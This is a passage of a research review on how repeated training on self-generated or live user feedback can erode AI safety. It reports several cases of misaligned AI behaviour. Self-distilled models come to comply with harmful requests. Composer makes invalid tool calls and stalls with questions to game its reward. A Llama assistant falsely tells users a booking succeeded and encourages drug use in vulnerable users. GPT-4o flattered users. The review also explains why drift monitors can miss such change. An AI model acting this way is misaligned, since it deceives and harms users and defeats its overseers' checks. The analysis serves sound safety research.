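The researchers also replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user, played by a smaller Qwen3 model. They tested two users, an enthusiastic learner and one who valued practical usefulness. Both had instructions to accept refusals, and their first comments praised the model for refusing. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31 percent to as much as 64 percent in the off-policy version and 55 percent in the on-policy one. In the on-policy version, the user had to be positive about every reply, so it also praised the model once it began to comply, which made the setting less benign in later rounds than at the start.

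Across six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the increase in compliance grew steadily with size. The smallest model became slightly safer, while the largest model's compliance rose by 64 percentage points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their context, so self-distillation has a larger effect to amplify. The small models also complied more often to begin with, which left less room for an increase, but that can't explain why the smallest one became safer.

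The effect did not require every training prompt to be harmful. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after off-policy training with "Excellent" on sets of 20 prompts, some harmful and the rest random harmless ones. The result for each mixed set comes from one trained model.

| Harmful requests among the 20 | Phi-4 14B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 31% |
| 5 | 90% | 72% |
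| 10 | 94% | 84% |
| 15 | 99% | 88% |
| 20 | 94% | 97% |

One on-policy run went the other way. With five harmful requests, Qwen3's compliance fell to 14 percent.

Training only on random harmless prompts did not cause misalignment. This is reassuring for everyday use, but the researchers call the work preliminary exploration and give no figures for it. When they instead selected harmless prompts to raise compliance, it rose to 70 percent for Phi-4 and 83 percent for Qwen3 in the off-policy version. A developer therefore can't establish that a training set is safe just by checking that each prompt is harmless.

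### What two model families say about the induction

These experiments refute, by counterexample, the general claim that a model which responds safely to its training prompts will produce a safe successor if the feedback is harmless. They also show that refusing harmful requests does not always have its own basin of attraction. Small departures from the original behaviour grew under this kind of update, whereas in a basin of attraction they would shrink.

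Christiano's argument makes stronger assumptions, several of which the experiments did not test. The starting models already complied with more than a quarter of the unsafe requests on SORRY-Bench, so the first model in the chain was not fully aligned. The process had no amplification step, and no person or stronger overseer inspected the successors. Refusing harmful requests is also different from corrigibility. A corrigible model might help its developers correct a successor, but these models could not, because the update only copied their token probabilities.

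Results from two families of open models can't show how common the effect is. Developers of larger commercial models may use other safety training, mix in other data or run safety tests between rounds, any of which could weaken the effect. The effect's increase with model size is a reason to test those larger models, but that increase was found in only one family, with one cue and in the off-policy version.

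### Monitoring drift from the first model

The frozen-teacher result suggests measuring each version against the original. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a monitor that does this. Their Goal Drift Index compares a model's current answer with its first answer to the same task and combines four measures:

0.38 × (change in meaning) + 0.29 × (change in the distribution of answers) + 0.21 × (change in format) + 0.12 × (change in vocabulary)

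The process stops if the index passes 0.44, if an answer breaks every rule in an explicit set, or if quality seems likely to decline.

The researchers tested the monitor with Qwen3-8B on 189 programming, mathematics and truthfulness tasks, for up to 20 cycles each. Average quality rose by 18 percent in programming, 17 percent in mathematics and 4 percent in truthfulness, and the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The model broke no rules in programming or mathematics but broke them 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, and 91 of these cases were fabrications.

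The experiment provides little evidence about successive trained models, because the model improved its answers in response to prompts and its parameters never changed. Sahoo and colleagues expect that an unmonitored process would have drifted further, but they did not run one, so the results don't show how much the monitor helped. They also give two inconsistent figures for how often the process settled, 27.5 and 91.5 percent.

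With these weights, even the largest possible change in meaning adds only 0.38 to the index, so an answer that reversed its meaning but kept its format and vocabulary would not reach the threshold unless the distribution of answers also changed. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't reveal a fault the first model already had, because it measures distance from that model.

The choice of monitored tasks matters as much as the formula. The models that became compliant with harmful requests through self-distillation still did well at mathematics and following instructions, so a monitor that sampled only such tasks could have missed the change. To catch it, developers would have to include harmful requests in the monitored set and compare the replies with the original model's throughout training.

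## Assistants retrained on live user feedback

A developer with enough users can shorten a training round from months to hours and use those users' reactions as the score. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that can release a new version every five hours.

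Software in the editor records how people respond to the current version of Composer. Other programs turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which training uses to adjust all the model's weights. Engineers then test the new version, including on their own benchmark, CursorBench, and release it if they find no significant regression. Because the cycle is short, almost all the data come from the version being trained, so the fresh-data condition nearly holds. In A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code rose 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell 3.13 percent, and response delays fell 10.3 percent.

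At this pace there can be 33 releases a week, and a test for significant regressions can miss a slow decline. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and each version solves about half of them. If the engineers run each version separately, a measured drop must exceed about 3.7 percentage points to be significant at the 5 percent level. A version that is truly 0.2 points worse than its predecessor would fail the test only about 6 percent of the time, and 33 such versions in a row would lose 6.6 points. Also comparing each candidate with last month's version would make the loss much easier to detect.

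### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, the engineers discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Training probably caused this indirectly. It makes badly scored attempts less likely, and since probabilities add up to 1, the alternatives become more likely, including an invalid call that has no score. The engineers fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

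The second, subtler fault arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. If a successful edit earns 1 point, a failed one loses 1 and a question earns nothing, asking is better whenever the edit is more likely to fail than succeed. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward function never penalized further questions, and the share of replies containing edits fell sharply. The engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function.

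Limiting the size of each update would not have prevented either fault. By the recorded reward, Composer was improving.

### What users can report

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, since any flaw in the data collection or the reward can become a target, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people with work to do are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes in effect "a bug report". The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) makes a similar case for a video recommender. Training on users' behaviour raised watch time by 0.610 percent, compared with 0.537 percent for training on a reward model. But watch time is itself user behaviour, so this result doesn't show whether the extra viewing was good for anyone.

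Meta's experience gives the argument some support. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested each of the eight versions developed after the public launch on users for a week, and seven raised engagement. The other, version 12, lowered engagement per active user by 2.9 percent, even though the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations. The live test had exposed overoptimisation, and the team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

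Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 61 percent of comparisons from its own latest batch of live chats, but in only 50 to 51 percent of those from the next three batches, which is about chance.

An engagement test can show that a reward model no longer predicts engagement, but harmful ways of keeping people engaged still count as successes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a mild version of this problem. They trained Meta's assistant partly on a model that predicted which replies would receive a heart reaction. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Optimising too strongly for hearts also led to repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often send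 a heart at the end of a conversation, so their feedback rewarded these endings instead of flagging them as a problem.

People also can't report problems they can't see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and within a few rounds it was telling them that the booking had succeeded. The assistant learned from ratings alone to make the same kind of false promise as in the refund example.

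The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped claiming success and began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This behaviour would be harder for a user or a filter to recognise as a fault.

In a simulated therapy setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and encouraged their drug use or violence, while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. This harm would hardly change an average over all users, and the affected users would give good ratings. The retrained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the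 harm in this setting.

The users in these experiments were language models, and one of the tasks was unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The results show that a model can learn through repeated training to find and exploit a small group of users whose feedback rewards harm, but they don't show how often real users give such feedback. Cursor's argument is most convincing for faults that interrupt someone's work. But an edit that introduces a security flaw may stay in the code for months, and it counts as a success when success is measured by whether users keep the edit.

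### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

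Testing reward changes separately could miss their combined effect. Suppose the original reward scores a flattering reply 1 point below a candid one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 0.4. Any one change leaves the flattering reply 0.6 points behind, but all three together put it 0.2 points ahead, so training favours it.

The combined update passed its tests too. Evaluations on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests also used thumbs ratings, so the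 release decision shared a source of bias with the new reward.

OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a whole section on avoiding it.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began a rollback to the earlier version that took about a day. Wide use revealed in two days what the tests had missed, as one would expect from Cursor's argument. But the flattery was blatant, and a milder change might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

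OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also decided to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when metrics look good.

### When preference training increases agreement

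Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact condition for a single round of training to make a model more sycophantic. They consider messages in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct it. Let p be the original policy's probability of agreeing. For the exact solution with a KL penalty of weight β, training changes this probability by

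p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct)/Z

M_agree is the average of exp(score/β) over the original policy's agreeing replies, M_correct is the average over its corrections, and Z is the average over all its replies. Agreement rises exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct.

If the penalty is strong, training increases agreement when agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. If it is weak, the exponential gives far more weight to the highest scores, so training can have the opposite effect. Suppose the assistant agrees 20 percent of the time and all its corrections score 0.5. Of its agreeing replies, 90 percent score 0 and 10 percent are skilful flattery that scores 3, for an average of 0.3. With a strong penalty (β = 10), training reduces agreement slightly, to 19.8 percent. With a weak one (β = 1), it raises agreement to 31 percent.

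The bias in the scores comes from the people who compare replies. If their choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward favours agreement on average when the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing reply to a correction are positive. People can prefer agreement in most comparisons without meeting this condition. If they prefer the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction on average.

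Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions to which they had added a user's mistaken view. For 30 to 40 percent of these prompts, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. They also conjecture, though this is still untested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, as with thumbs ratings from users, because that person may share the mistake.

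The theorems cover one round, but the same condition applies to a second if the policy from the first round replaces the original. The table continues the example with β = 10, the same scores and a reference policy that changes every round.

| Rounds | Share of replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 19.8% |
| 3 | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.1% |
| 10 | 30.6% |
| 20 | 79.1% |

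Agreement stays below its starting level for three rounds and then rises. Skilful flattery grows each round, from 10 percent of agreeing replies at the start to 69 percent after ten rounds, which eventually makes M_agree the larger average. A developer who tested the first update would correctly find that it reduced sycophancy, but would be wrong to expect the same of later updates. If the penalty always referred to the original policy, the share would stay at 19.8 percent.

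The factor p(1 − p) also changes between rounds. When a model almost never agrees with a false belief, p is close to zero and a round of training has little effect on it. Each increase in p towards one half makes the next round's effect larger for the same difference in scores.

To prevent amplification, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score of every agreeing reply. When M_agree is the larger, the penalty is

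β × log(M_agree/M_correct)

One training method provably gives the policy closest to the result of ordinary training among those that agree with users no more often than the original. Because the requirement allows no increase, it carries over to later rounds even if each policy is compared only with the previous one. In practice, a program has to detect agreement, and training can exploit its mistakes. Small increases could then add up unless developers also compare each version with the original.

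### Short-sighted learners under outer selection

A developer might hope to prevent a system from manipulating its users by rewarding it only for its current reply, so that it gains nothing by making users easier to please later. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this protection lasts when another process selects among learners over many rounds. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs, an idea close to performative prediction. They call an incentive to cause such a shift *hidden* if the learner does not act on it.

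In their main test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, while cooperating adds 1 to the reward at the next step. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should therefore defect. Cooperation counts as a failure in this test because the learner gives up immediate reward to improve its own future situation. With a discount factor of zero, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm almost always learned to defect.

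The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common method for tuning learning algorithms. Many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, a program replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, including what they have learned, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The program ranked learners only by their reward at the last step of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each still had the same short-sighted objective.

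This happens because a learner's latest reward partly depends on its earlier behaviour. A learner that has just switched to defecting earns 0.5 at first and −0.5 on each later step, while a steady cooperator earns 0. The program therefore tends to copy cooperators. An outer process that instead used the total reward over the interval also produced cooperation, but only when intervals were longer than one step.

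A learner can also lose its short-sightedness without outer selection. Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of zero and no outer process. It usually repeats its last move, so it tends to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards are higher, and this raises its estimate of the reward for cooperating. Krueger and colleagues had to choose special starting conditions to get this result.

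The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the cooperator gains no advantage in selection. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without outer selection, although with ten learners and selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

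Swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, in which each recommendation changed users' interests and their loyalty to the site. Recommenders that population-based training selected for accuracy became accurate sooner than those trained without it, but they also changed their users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. Swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. The researchers think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment become different over time, so the best recommendations differ between copies.

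A/B tests can act as an outer process of this kind. Nie and colleagues train on single replies but judge each version by a week of engagement from the same group of users. If a version makes people more dependent on it, engagement will rise in its own test group. Choosing among a few releases is much weaker selection than repeatedly copying the best of up to 1,000 learners, so the experiment that did the latter gives developers a reason to check for the effect but doesn't show that it has occurred. Developers could move users between versions every day, as in context swapping, but then they could no longer measure how satisfied people are after weeks with one version. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it would also reward a model for changing what satisfies them.

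The test is harder to apply to language models. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes training a language model on the prisoner's dilemma with a short-sighted reward and checking whether it cooperates anyway, but reports no results. A reader objected that a model might cooperate only because it was imitating a far-sighted character from its training text. One suggestion is to run the test in an invented language, where imitation would be less likely to explain the result.
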